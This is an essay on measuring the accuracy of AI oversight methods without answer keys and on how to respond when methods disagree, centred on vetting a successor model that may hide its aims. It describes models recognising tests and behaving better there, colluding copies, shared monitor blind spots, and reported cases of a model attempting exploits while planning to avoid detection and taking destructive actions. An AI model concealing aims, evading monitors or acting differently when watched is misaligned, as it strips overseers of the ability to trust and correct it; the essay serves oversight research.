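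## Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Overseers can count how often their methods agree even when they have no reference answer. Statisticians showed in the 1970s how to estimate each observer's accuracy from such counts. The calculation relies on an assumption about how the errors overlap, and overseers can't test that assumption from the counts themselves.

### Three methods and no answer key

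Suppose an overseer runs several methods on many assessments, half of them sound and half flawed, and each method is equally likely to be wrong about either kind. Let p₁ and p₂ be the accuracies of two methods. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent, their agreement rate is

a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Doubling this and subtracting one gives

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

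The quantity 2p − 1 is 0 for a method that does no better than a coin toss and 1 for a perfect one. A single pair gives one equation with two unknowns, which has no unique solution. A third method adds one unknown and two equations, so the numbers match. Multiplying the two equations that involve the first method and dividing by the third equation gives

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

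If methods 1 and 2 agree on 74% of assessments, methods 1 and 3 on 66%, and methods 2 and 3 on 62%, then (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8, and method 1 is 90% accurate. The same steps give 80% for method 2 and 70% for method 3. If every pair agrees on 68%, (2p₁ − 1)² is 0.36 and each method is 80% accurate.

The square root could also be negative, which would make each method 20% accurate. Three methods that are nearly always wrong agree as often as three that are nearly always right, so the overseer has to assume the methods are more accurate than chance.

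The assumption of equal error rates matters too. Three methods that pass everything are conditionally independent, since their verdicts never vary, and they always agree. The equation would estimate their accuracy at 100%, but they are right about half of the assessments.

### The same verdicts from worse methods

Now suppose that each of the three methods is right on only 60% of assessments, and that their errors overlap. In every pair, both methods are right on 44% of assessments and both are wrong on 24%, so they agree on 68%, as before.

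| Share of assessments | 80% accurate, independent errors | 60% accurate, overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 51.2% | 36% |
| Two right, one wrong | 38.4% | 24% |
| One right, two wrong | 9.6% | 24% |
| All three wrong | 0.8% | 16% |
| Verdicts unanimous | 52% | 52% |
| Verdicts split two to one | 48% | 48% |

The overseer sees only the last two rows. Looking at individual verdicts doesn't help, because if the errors overlap in the same way on sound and flawed work, all three methods pass 26% of assessments in both cases, all three flag another 26%, and each of the six possible splits makes up 8%. A larger sample would only measure the same percentages more precisely. (The pairwise figures allow the share on which all three are wrong to lie anywhere from 8% to 24%, and the table uses the middle value.)

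A unanimous verdict is right 98% of the time in the first case and 69% in the second.

Agreement puts a ceiling on accuracy. When the three methods' verdicts split, as they do in 48% of assessments, at least one method is wrong. The average error rate is therefore at least 16% (48% divided by three), and average accuracy is at most 84%. But any average accuracy between 16% and 84% can produce the same verdicts. The second column is more realistic for methods that rely on language-model judges, whose mistakes are known to overlap.

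### From patient records to noun phrases

The idea has been rediscovered in several fields, and each version resolves the ambiguity with a different assumption. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied patient records, where clinicians may record the same fact differently and the true answer is unknown. Their model gives each observer a separate error rate for each possible true answer, so it can describe an observer who marks everything as correct. It also assumes that observers' errors are independent given the true answer.

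The algorithm alternates between guessing the answers and guessing the error rates. A simplified version, which assumes all three methods are equally accurate, can be applied to the verdicts above. It starts by treating the majority as right, which makes each method right on all the unanimous assessments and two thirds of the split ones, or 84% overall. If the methods were 84% accurate and independent, a unanimous verdict would be right 99.3% of the time and a two-to-one majority 84% of the time. Recalculating each method's accuracy with these probabilities as weights gives 81.1%. Another round gives 80.3%, and the estimate settles at 80%. It also settles at 80% for the 60% methods, since their verdicts are the same.

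Medical researchers often have only two tests for a disease, and neither is a gold standard. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, estimated the error rates of two such tests by applying both to two populations where the disease is not equally common. Each test is assumed to have the same two error rates in both populations, one for sick people and one for healthy people. The second population therefore provides more test results but adds only one unknown, its share of sick people.

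| Design | Independent observed figures | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |

*Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) lists the method's assumptions: there are at least two populations, each test has the same error rates in every population, and the tests are conditionally independent. The second assumption can fail in medicine, because a test that detects advanced disease in hospital patients may miss early disease in people who feel well. An overseer of AI systems might use older and newer models as the two populations. But if newer models conceal their aims better, the methods will pass flawed work from them more often than from older models.

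A shared blind spot predictably leads the overseer to overrate both the oversight methods and the work. Suppose two methods each pass 90% of sound work and 20% of flawed work, and the overseer applies them to one batch that is 80% sound and another that is 50% sound. If the methods are conditionally independent, Hui and Walter's equations recover all these figures. If the methods share the blind spot from the earlier example, which covers 10% of flawed work, 67% of the first batch and 46% of the second pass both methods, instead of 66% and 43%. The equations then give each method a false-pass rate of 9.8%, about half the true rate, and put the sound shares at 83% and 56%.

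*Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, a thesis by Torrance (1994), covers how dependent errors between tests affect such estimates. As a simple case, suppose all three methods in the three-method equation are 80% accurate. Two are model judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, roughly what Chen measured between model families, and the third is a probe whose errors are independent of theirs. The judges agree with each other on 84% of assessments and with the probe on 68%. The equation then gives estimated accuracies of 91% for each judge and 72% for the probe. An overseer who weighted the methods by these estimates would give too little weight to the probe, the only independent check.

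Machine-learning researchers worked on this problem because they often have many classifiers and little labelled data. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, used the covariance of the classifiers' predictions. Under conditional independence, the covariance of any two classifiers' predictions is the product of two numbers, one for each classifier, which is the same structure as in the agreement equation. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies Hui and Walter's approach to classifiers that receive a stream of new data, and still assumes independence.

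In 2014 Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, tried to relax that assumption. Their main example was a system called NELL, which learns to sort noun phrases into categories such as cities. One of its classifiers looks at spelling (a name ending in "burgh" may be a city), and another looks at the surrounding words, such as "mayor of". If e₁ and e₂ are the error rates of two classifiers and e₁₂ is the share of phrases on which both are wrong, then

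a₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂.

This holds whether or not the errors are independent. Both cases in the table satisfy it, since 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.08 and 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.48 both equal 0.68. With N classifiers there are 2^N − N − 1 such equations, one for every group of two or more, and 2^N − 1 unknown error rates. There are always N more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many solutions fit. Three classifiers give four equations and seven unknowns, and ten give 1,013 equations and 1,023 unknowns.

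Platanios and colleagues therefore pick the solution in which the errors come closest to being independent. On two sets of real data, their estimates were within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. This is good evidence that the errors of those classifiers were not far from independent, or at least that the data contained nothing like the 60% case. For the 60% methods, the procedure would choose the 80% solution, because its errors are perfectly independent. Platanios and colleagues mention that one could instead pick the most optimistic solution, which here would be 84%.

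Platanios, Dubey and Mitchell (2016), in a paper with the same main title, report similar accuracy with a Bayesian model. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, added logical rules, for example that nothing is both a city and an animal, and that every cat is an animal. If all the city classifiers and all the animal classifiers accept the same phrase, at least one of the two groups must be unanimously wrong. Agreement counts alone never reveal a unanimous mistake. The rules can also exclude the solution in which every method is worse than chance, which otherwise fits as well as the right one. On four data sets, the estimates were again within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. As with consistency checks, a shared mistake that breaks no rule goes unnoticed.

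### Certifying a classifier better than its markers

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) gives a way to show that a classifier is more accurate than the people who label its test data, even when nobody has the true labels. It compares an upper limit on the people's accuracy with a lower limit on the classifier's, so it doesn't need an exact figure for either.

The upper limit on accuracy holds if, when one annotator is right, another is at least as likely to be right as usual. The rate at which two annotators agree is then at least the product of their accuracies. If two equally accurate annotators agree on 68% of questions, their accuracy can be at most √0.68, or about 82%.

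The lower limit is the rate at which the classifier agrees with the annotators' combined answer. It requires a stronger assumption, that when the combined answer is wrong, the classifier is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. On yes-or-no questions, the classifier must be right on at least half of those the combined answer gets wrong. The 60% methods don't meet this condition. When one of them is wrong, another is also wrong in 24 cases out of 40, so the rule would give a lower limit of 68% for a method whose accuracy is 60%.

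Xu and colleagues tested both assumptions on two tasks where they had the correct answers. Ten annotators named the most common colour or shape among the 20 to 40 objects in each of 100 images. The annotators averaged 84% accuracy on colour and 54% on shape, and the assumptions held in both tasks. On the shape task, however, the margin was modest for the weaker of two classifiers, which was right on 58% of the images that the annotators' combined answer got wrong.

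They then applied the method to language tasks with no true answers. In judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, the average annotator could be at most 93.9% accurate, and the best classifier they considered, StructBERT, agreed with the combined labels 97.1% of the time. In deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 87.9% and 91.9%. They were 62% confident that the classifier beat the average annotator on the first task and more than 99.9% confident on the second.

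Those confidence figures account only for random variation in which test questions were drawn, not for the possibility that the assumptions are false. There is reason to doubt the second assumption here, because developers train such classifiers on labels from annotators much like those who labelled the test. A classifier may learn the annotators' mistakes and so agree with them more often. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true labels, where possible, to check the assumptions.

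### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

All the methods so far give the most credit to whoever agrees with the others, which is a mistake when one participant knows something the others don't. In a talk on peer prediction, Qiu and colleagues use a geometry problem to show another way to identify the expert. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around a circle of radius 3, and the question is how many times it turns. It turns four times, but most people say three. The problem appeared in the 1982 SAT, the American university entrance test, and even the people who set it got it wrong. Someone who knows the answer is four can usually guess that most others will say three, but those who say three don't expect anyone to say four. A person who knows no geometry can therefore identify the expert by checking who predicts the others' answers without being predicted by them.

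*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) turns this into a method for evaluating and training language models. Several participant models answer a question. A separate model, called the expert even though it may be weak, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing another participant's answer. The second participant's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. If its answer raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 40%, it scores log(0.4/0.1), or about 1.39.

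They prove that honest answering is an equilibrium if all the models share a prior, meaning they agree in advance on how likely each combination of answers is. No participant gains by lying while the others are honest, and no other equilibrium gives higher rewards. They call the shared prior unrealistic, and show that honesty is still approximately optimal without it if the pool of participants and experts is large and diverse enough.

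In the main training experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Training on peer-prediction scores recovered most of the loss, although the expert model used for scoring had only 135 million parameters. Ordinary training with a 7-billion-parameter model as judge recovered less. When the researchers compared scores for honest and deceptive participants, a model judge did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap grew, including when participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. The researchers' explanation is that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it relies more on what the participants tell it, and a misleading answer harms its predictions more noticeably.

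The results on correctness are less impressive. With a 500-million-parameter expert, scores had a correlation of 0.19 with whether individual answers were right. With a 7-billion-parameter expert the correlation was −0.16, while a judge of that size had 0.24. Individual answers are noisy, and averaging by subject gives stronger correlations in some subjects, such as 0.80 for mathematics, but the figure was 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best, so relying on the method requires some ground truth.

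Peer prediction also depends on who else is answering. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one participant was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. A much smaller expert was more resistant to deception, even with a deceptive majority, though not on every measure. The theorems cover one participant lying alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem. Copies of one model with the same hidden aim could collude without communicating.

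This scoring would not distinguish the 80% methods from the 60% ones. If the answers are bare verdicts, the score depends only on how often each combination of verdicts occurs, which is the same in both cases. An expert that had learned those patterns would give every method an average score of 0.066 in both. Longer answers, like those Qiu and colleagues tested, contain reasoning that an expert might partly follow. Even then, "honest" in the theorem means reporting the answer one has reached, so participants who sincerely share a false belief about the successor would earn good scores for stating it.

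### Experts who can only rule answers out

The specialists in Yin and colleagues' study, such as the cardiologist described earlier, provide information about the correct answer itself, which agreement can't provide. The full protocol sends each question to a randomly chosen specialist and asks only whether the answer lies in their field. A yes gives the correct answer, and a no rules out one option.

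On existing question sets, the estimates were roughly right on average but varied a lot. On MMLU-Pro, 300 ruled-out options gave an average estimate of 77.0% for a model that scored 78.0% on the full answer key. Over three repetitions, the estimates had a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with under 2 points for estimates from 300 ordinary answers. Adding a larger number of ruled-out options to the ordinary answers gave 78.0%, with slightly less spread than the ordinary answers alone. Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to choose between automatically generated designs for AI agents, and the chosen designs outperformed several that people had written.

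The labels came from the existing answer keys, not from specialists. Real specialists would make mistakes, and might not rule out wrong options evenly. Suppose a system is right on 70% of four-option questions and, on each of the rest, always picks the same tempting wrong option. If specialists are tempted too and never rule that option out, the system will never pick an excluded option, and the formula will estimate its accuracy at 100%. Specialists and systems can therefore make the same mistakes, just as two judges can.

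The formula doesn't apply to a yes-or-no question, but Yin and colleagues suggest recasting some problems as a choice among several options. When software fails, for example, the engineers for each component may be able to rule out their own. People checking the successor's assessment could do the same if they already had reason to think it flawed. One could rule out the logging and another the honesty tests, even if none of them could find the flaw.

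### How few known answers are enough

An overseer needs very little outside information to tell the two cases in the table apart. Suppose the overseer learns the correct answer for 20 assessments, chosen at random from those on which the first two methods agree. If the methods are 80% accurate and independent, one agreed verdict in 17 is wrong, so the overseer should find about one error. If they are 60% accurate with overlapping errors, six in 17 are wrong, and the overseer should find about seven. An overseer who picks the 60% case when four or more of the 20 verdicts are wrong, and the 80% case otherwise, will be mistaken about 3% of the time if the methods are 80% accurate and 4% of the time if they are 60% accurate.

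The overseer learns more from 20 answers to cases where the methods agree than from 20 chosen from the whole set, because the agreed verdicts contain the shared mistakes. If the overseer marks one method on 20 assessments chosen from the whole set and calls it good when at least 15 are right, the test wrongly rejects an 80% accurate method 20% of the time and wrongly accepts a 60% accurate method 13% of the time.

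The overseer could also estimate the methods' accuracy by comparing them with one trusted method. Suppose the overseer knows that a fourth method is 90% accurate and that its errors are independent of the others'. It would agree with an 80% accurate method on 74% of assessments and with a 60% accurate method on 58%. About a hundred assessments would distinguish the two nearly as reliably as the 20 known answers, without anyone having to find out which assessments were sound. But someone must first have established the fourth method's accuracy and independence, which also takes known answers.

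For hidden aims, known answers would have to come from model organisms and from comparison models that developers have good reason to think are clean. The sandbagging experiment described earlier used five models, so 20 would take more work but would not be unreasonable. It would be harder to make sure that the known cases resemble the unknown ones. Suppose the methods are 80% accurate with independent errors on planted aims, but 60% accurate with overlapping errors on aims that a successor developed by itself. The 20 known answers would correctly show that the methods are good at finding planted aims, but would not reveal the lower accuracy on the successor's own aims. The agreement rate might not reveal it either, because it could be 68% for both kinds of model.

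## What disagreement between methods should trigger

When two methods disagree about the same work, at least one of them is wrong. Whether the methods share a blind spot determines what the disagreement implies about the work.

In the earlier example, half of the 1,000 assessments are sound, and each of the two methods passes 90% of sound work and 20% of flawed work. If there is a blind spot, it covers 10% of flawed work.

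| Verdicts | Sound | Flawed, if the methods are independent | Flawed, if they share the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes | 405 | 20 | 55.6 |
| One pass, one flag | 90 | 160 | 88.9 |
| Two flags | 5 | 320 | 355.6 |

If the methods are independent, one passes and the other flags 250 assessments. Of these, 90 are sound, so the probability that a disputed assessment is sound is 0.36. With the shared blind spot, the methods disagree on 179 assessments, of which 90 are sound, and the probability is 0.50.

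When two methods share a blind spot, their agreement is worth less, but a split verdict is also less worrying. Neither method ever flags a blind-spot flaw, so once one of them has raised a flag, any flaw must be of the ordinary kind, and the other method passes only one in nine of those. A pass alongside a flag therefore multiplies the odds that the work is sound by 0.9/(1/9), or 8.1, compared with only 1.6 for a pass alongside another pass.

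An overseer usually won't know which column of the table applies, but the response is the same either way, because disagreement between the methods leaves confidence no higher than it was before the checks.

### Methods that never disagree

Imperfect methods should sometimes disagree. With these error rates, two independent methods would disagree on 18% of sound work and 32% of flawed work, and so on at least 18% of any batch on average. They would agree on every one of 20 assessments less than 2% of the time.

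If two methods never disagree, the overseer may be counting one method twice. The debate and the decomposition might, for example, use the same judge, whose view of the conclusion neither procedure changes. The second pass then adds nothing, and confidence after two passes is 0.82 instead of 0.95. Or both methods may be much better than anyone thought, since two perfect methods would never disagree either. The overseer can distinguish these cases by planting flaws in 20 assessments. An excellent pair would flag nearly all of them, while a single method counted twice would miss about four, the same four in both sets of verdicts.

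Developers can unintentionally make agreement between methods less informative. If they adjust a probe's threshold until its verdicts match the debate's, or retire whichever method raises alarms that the others don't, the remaining methods will agree more and more. In *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, Stegenga (2009) cites the same worry about laboratory techniques, which scientists often calibrate against existing ones. He also describes how several ways of preparing samples for the electron microscope all showed a structure that biologists now consider an artefact.

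### Choosing a decision rule

Overseers need a rule that turns several verdicts into one decision. The strictest rule blocks the work if any method flags it. A majority rule blocks it if most methods flag it, and a weighted vote gives some verdicts more influence than others.

Suppose the overseer uses all four methods and each raises a false alarm on 5% of sound work. If the false alarms are independent, all four methods pass a piece of sound work with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.815. The strictest rule, which blocks work if any method raises an alarm, therefore blocks about 18.5% of sound work.

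| Flags needed to block | Sound work it blocks | Flawed work it accepts, independent methods | Flawed work it accepts, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18.5% | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Two | 1.4% | 2.7% | 10.5% |
| Three (a majority) | 0.05% | 18.1% | 15.7% |

If the methods are independent, the two-flag rule lets through about 17 times as many flawed assessments as the strict rule, so the strict rule is worth its false alarms. With the shared blind spot, the strict rule blocks 13 times as much sound work as the two-flag rule and catches only another half a percent of the flawed work. The majority rule hardly ever blocks sound work, but with independent methods it misses nearly as many flaws as one method alone would.

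In a weighted vote, each verdict counts in proportion to the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. If a method catches 80% of unsound work and wrongly flags 5% of sound work, a pass multiplies the odds that the work is sound by 0.95/0.2, or 4.75, and a flag divides them by 0.8/0.05, or 16. So one flag outweighs one pass even when the methods are equally good. A flag from a probe as accurate as the one Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested, which caught 95% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-alarm rate, would divide the odds by 95, and three passes from the other methods would be just enough to cancel it.

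Adding weights in this way assumes conditional independence, and a shared blind spot can reverse the result. If all four methods share one, the work has a 0.975 probability of being sound after three passes and one flag, but 0.89 after four passes. The flag raises the probability because it shows that any flaw is one the other three methods would probably have caught. The strict rule would block the work in the first case and release it in the second.

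It would be reckless to treat a flag as reassuring on these grounds, because the calculation assumes that no method can detect flaws in the blind spot. Suppose that three of the methods share the blind spot and the fourth, perhaps a probe, catches 80% of flaws of every kind. If only the probe flags the work, the probability that the work is sound is 0.35. If only one of the other three flags it, the probability is 0.96. A rule that counts flags treats these two cases alike. A weighted vote could separate them, but only if the overseer gave the probe the most weight, and estimates based on agreement tend to give an independent method too little.

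An overseer should block the work when the odds that it is sound are lower than the harm of accepting flawed work divided by the harm of blocking sound work. With independent methods and even starting odds, three passes and one flag leave odds of 6.7 to 1 that the work is sound. Those odds are high enough to accept the work if a missed flaw would do five times as much harm as a needless delay, but not if it would do a hundred times as much.

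For routine work that people can easily undo, such as small code changes, it is sensible to require two flags or a majority before blocking. If 99% of 10,000 changes are sound, blocking on a single flag stops about 1,840 sound changes to catch about 100 faulty ones, and reviewers would probably stop reading the flags. Requiring two flags blocks about 140 sound changes and still catches 97 faulty ones. One flag should be enough to block the release of the successor, because a missed hidden aim could be catastrophic and a needless block would only delay the release.

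### Stopping when two programs differ

Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus and Swedish railway systems mentioned earlier act on disagreement without working out which program is wrong. The A310's two programs run on separate microprocessors, and the system compares their outputs continuously. If the outputs differ by more than a set threshold, the system disconnects after a preset delay. The railway signals around Gothenburg turn red if their two programs give different results.

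Both designs depend on having a safe state, a condition that is acceptable whichever program was right. Stopping the trains is usually safe. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so the A310's designers relied on backup procedures that let the crew fly on and land without the system. The threshold and the delay also matter, because the two microprocessors run out of step and may differ briefly when nothing is wrong.

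Neither system responds when both programs make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system, and a report of common faults in about half of the redundant software systems in use in Europe. They also note that redundancy can make a system less reliable because it adds components that can fail. Similarly, each extra method can wrongly stop a release. Under the strict rule, ten methods with a 5% false alarm rate each would block about 40% of sound work.

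For an AI developer considering a successor model, the nearest equivalent of a red signal is to keep using the current model and keep the successor away from real work. That has to include work inside the company, where a successor with hidden aims could do harm before any customer saw it. This is a good safe state because people already have experience with the current model. But the assessment of the current model may have been wrong, and if the flag concerns a flaw that both models could have inherited, keeping the old one doesn't remove the danger.

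A developer that holds back a successor also loses revenue and time, and competitors may not wait. The successor might be safer in some respects than the model it would replace. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external test of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that a model reads. Holding back a model like that would leave users with one that attackers can hijack more easily. Under the strict rule, a developer that releases four models a year would hold back a sound one about every 16 months.

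Once people depend on a model, withdrawing it is more like stopping an aircraft in flight than stopping a train. The developer needs to have an older model still running, or staff who can still do the job, before the methods disagree. Responding to a disagreement is much easier before release.

### Evidence that cannot simply be added up

Deciding what to do after a disagreement is harder when the methods answer slightly different questions. Stegenga argues that this is normal in science. Different methods usually disagree, and scientists have no agreed rule for combining the results, but philosophers praise robustness using cases like Perrin's, in which different methods agreed.

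Stegenga says evidence can be discordant in two ways. It is inconsistent when one experiment supports a claim and another supports its denial, and incongruous when the experiments yield such different kinds of result that comparing them takes further assumptions. The evidence on whether influenza spreads through the air was discordant in both ways. Clinicians thought it spread by contact, because outbreaks didn't scatter over long distances and staff rarely caught it unless they gave close care. Some virologists and occupational health experts pointed to animal studies, mathematical models and an outbreak on a grounded aeroplane as evidence that it was airborne.

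Health authorities still had to choose masks for their staff. Surgical masks were cheap and adequate against contact transmission, but an airborne virus required expensive masks fitted to each face. Britain's Department of Health appealed to the "balance of evidence" without explaining how it had weighed the evidence. Stegenga concludes that robustness is "worse than useless" in such cases, because having many kinds of evidence caused the difficulty.

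*Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) replies with cases from clinical research and defends robustness as an aim that guides inquiry. On this view, disagreement gives researchers a reason to find out why their methods differ. Stegenga has also argued that an impossibility theorem applies to combining evidence, similar to the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no voting rule meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Lehtinen's *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence* (2013) answers that combining evidence differs from voting in relevant ways, so the theorem directs attention to the wrong issues. One difference is that Arrow's voters only rank their options, while a likelihood ratio measures how strongly a verdict counts.

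Stegenga's pessimism goes too far if it means that no rule exists for combining discordant evidence, because Bayes' rule is one. But using it requires knowing how often the methods fail together, and nobody knows that for hidden aims. Incongruity is also a problem for overseers, because turning a probe's reading into a flag depends on the assumption, described earlier, that the successor represents deception much as the probe's training examples did. The debate may well have passed the assessment without anyone discussing that assumption.

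Overseers can decline to release the successor while they investigate, an advantage the health authorities lacked because they had to recommend some mask.

### A graded response

If the debate passes the assessment but the probe flags the successor, the successor should go into the safe state at once and stay there during the investigation. Otherwise, a slow investigation would have the same effect as releasing it.

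The easiest next step is to repeat the checks. The A310's delay similarly ignores differences that don't last. Repetition can expose a random error, such as an unlucky sample of test sessions, but not a lasting bias. The overseer should repeat the debate as well as the probe, and keep every result. Rerunning only the probe until the successor passes would weaken the probe in the same way as retraining the successor until it passes.

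If the disagreement persists, the investigators should look for the premise that makes the two verdicts incompatible. The probe's verdict might depend on the assumption that its activation pattern means concealment in this particular model, and the debate's on the assumption that the successor behaves the same in tests as elsewhere. Sometimes this search ends the disagreement by showing that the methods used different definitions of a hidden aim and that each verdict was correct under its own definition. The overseers then have to decide which definition they care about.

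When a probe flags a successor model for a concealed aim and a debate clears it, researchers can design a test on which the two methods predict different results. Perhaps the probe fires whenever a model discusses secrecy, and the test sessions contained a lot of such discussion. Researchers could check this by running the probe while the successor summarises a spy novel. If the probe fires there too, its original flag is weak evidence of a concealed aim. If it doesn't, that explanation fails and the flag still counts as evidence. Researchers could also suppress the activation pattern the probe detected and repeat the behavioural tests. If the pattern reflects a concealed aim, the successor's behaviour may change, whereas the debate's verdict gives no reason to expect a change.

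When no such test settles the matter, a held-out method can supply fresh evidence, provided that it doesn't share the blind spot. In the two-method example, a third independent method raises confidence from 0.36 to 0.72 if it passes the work and lowers confidence to 0.07 if it flags the work. Even after the third method passes the work, the overseer is less confident than after the single pass at the start, which raised confidence to 0.82.

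If the disagreement remains unresolved after all of this, overseers should not rely on the successor. They could still let it do work that people can check completely, inside a sandbox where it would have little opportunity to act on a hidden aim.

### Letting the models settle it

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models that disagree can find the disputed premise themselves. The test used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. A much weaker model, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, read each pair's discussion and gave the final answer.

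In an ordinary debate, each strong model had to defend its first answer. In the new procedure, disagreement resolution, both tried to find the right answer. In each of up to five rounds, each model read the other's argument, identified the crux (the premise, inference or sub-question on which they differed), and then kept its answer or adopted the other's. In a third arrangement, the two models didn't interact, and the judge read their separate arguments.

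| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Answer of the more accurate strong model | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of those 10. Most of the gain came from GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, for which it was 21 percentage points. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was only four points, and separate arguments did slightly better than either procedure. Stronger judges did about three points better with debate.

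As the last row of the table shows, an overseer would have done better, on average, by always taking the more accurate model's answer than by having the two models discuss the question. Overseers of the successor wouldn't know which model was more accurate, but the comparison suggests that the discussion mostly helped the weak judge defer to the stronger models.

The two models ended in agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini as judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. Since the final answers were wrong 38% of the time, the models must have agreed on a wrong answer on about a third of the questions, even though one of them had started with the right one. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap and warn that it could lead people to rely too heavily on the models. Stated confidence didn't protect against it, since GPT-4o and GLM-4.6 seem to have been about as confident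 when they abandoned a right answer as when they kept one.

The conditions were also favourable. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that a dishonest model would undermine their procedure as much as it would undermine debate. By design, one of the models was always right at the start, whereas the judges of the successor could all be wrong.

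An agreement trap is particularly harmful to triangulation because it replaces a useful warning with an agreement that provides little evidence. If models discuss a disagreement, the overseer should first record both original verdicts, then treat any later agreement as a hypothesis to test. The models could still be very useful for identifying the crux of the disagreement, which investigators can then settle by experiment. Probes have an advantage here because argument can't change their readings.

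### Explaining away the flag

People can explain away a disagreement. Every oversight method has known faults, so someone who wants to release the successor can always find a reason to doubt the method that flagged it, such as a probe's past false alarms or a judge's weakness in statistics. The reason may be correct, but if the overseers wouldn't have looked for it after a pass, they are correcting the methods' false alarms and not their missed problems.

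Suppose reviewers dismiss 90% of false alarms but only half of the real ones. A method with 5% false alarms and 20% false passes would then let through 99.5% of sound work and 60% of flawed work. The likelihood ratio of a pass would fall from 4.75 to 1.7, even though the reviewers judge flags much better than chance. Dismissing half of all flags at random would lower the ratio further.

An overseer who has good reason to dismiss a flag still shouldn't count it as a pass. If the probe does flag any mention of secrecy, the overseer should ignore its result and rely on the debate's pass alone. The overseer should also reconsider earlier assessments that the probe passed, since a probe that responds to the topic of secrecy may have missed concealment in sessions about something else.

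Developers can limit the temptation by writing down their planned response before they see any verdict. The plan should state the threshold for each method, which tests could discredit a flag, who decides, and what happens if the tests are unfinished on the planned release date. The person who decides should preferably not be responsible for that date. A fixed plan can be too rigid if a software fault caused the flag, so it should include a quick check for faults, such as running the probe on an older model with a known result. If the developers later depart from the plan, they should have to record and explain the departure.

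### What developers have done

Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, describe several partial conflicts between a model's internals and its behaviour. Most concern awareness of being tested. A model may behave well in a test while its activations show that it has recognised the test, sometimes without mentioning this in its output. Its good behaviour is then weaker evidence of how it would act outside tests.

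In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes repeating its automated audits, along with tests of deception, sycophancy and biology knowledge, while suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested. If the model behaves well only because it knows it is being tested, this should make it behave worse; otherwise, its behaviour should change little. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that Anthropic found modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and limited effects on the other evaluations. Anthropic accepted that the model might be somewhat more willing to take part in misuse in real use than its evaluations suggested. thezvi agreed that the effect on the results was small so far.

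Changing activations could also disturb a model in ways unrelated to tests. Researchers can check for that by making changes of the same size in random directions. If the random changes cause as much misbehavior, the suppression experiment provides little evidence about test awareness.

The result for Claude Opus 4.7 was more troubling. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that suppressing test awareness increased deception more than it had in earlier models, but that fewer than 1% of transcripts in the baseline audit mentioned evaluation. Anthropic noted that the finding needed further work and hadn't fully resolved it before release. It also gave a near-final draft of the alignment section to another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, which commented on the time pressure and the open questions about test awareness. Anthropic broadly agreed and published the comments.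 A model from the same developer isn't an independent reviewer, but publishing its criticisms let outsiders see the unresolved conflict.

Anthropic found hidden test awareness in Mythos Preview itself. harshitrathod (2026) puts the rate at about 29% of behavioural test transcripts and reports that Anthropic, given its other evidence, considered this low enough to keep its conclusions about the model's behaviour. TechRadar reports a rate of 7.6% of interactions, presumably from a different sample. It also describes a model that attempted exploits and planned a clean-up to avoid detection, where internal signals of concealment supported what the behaviour already suggested.

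Later cards follow a similar pattern. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far, and that the trend deserves close observation. The Mythos 5 card describes a model that behaves well in most tests but sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and whose internals indicate that it is aware they are transgressive.

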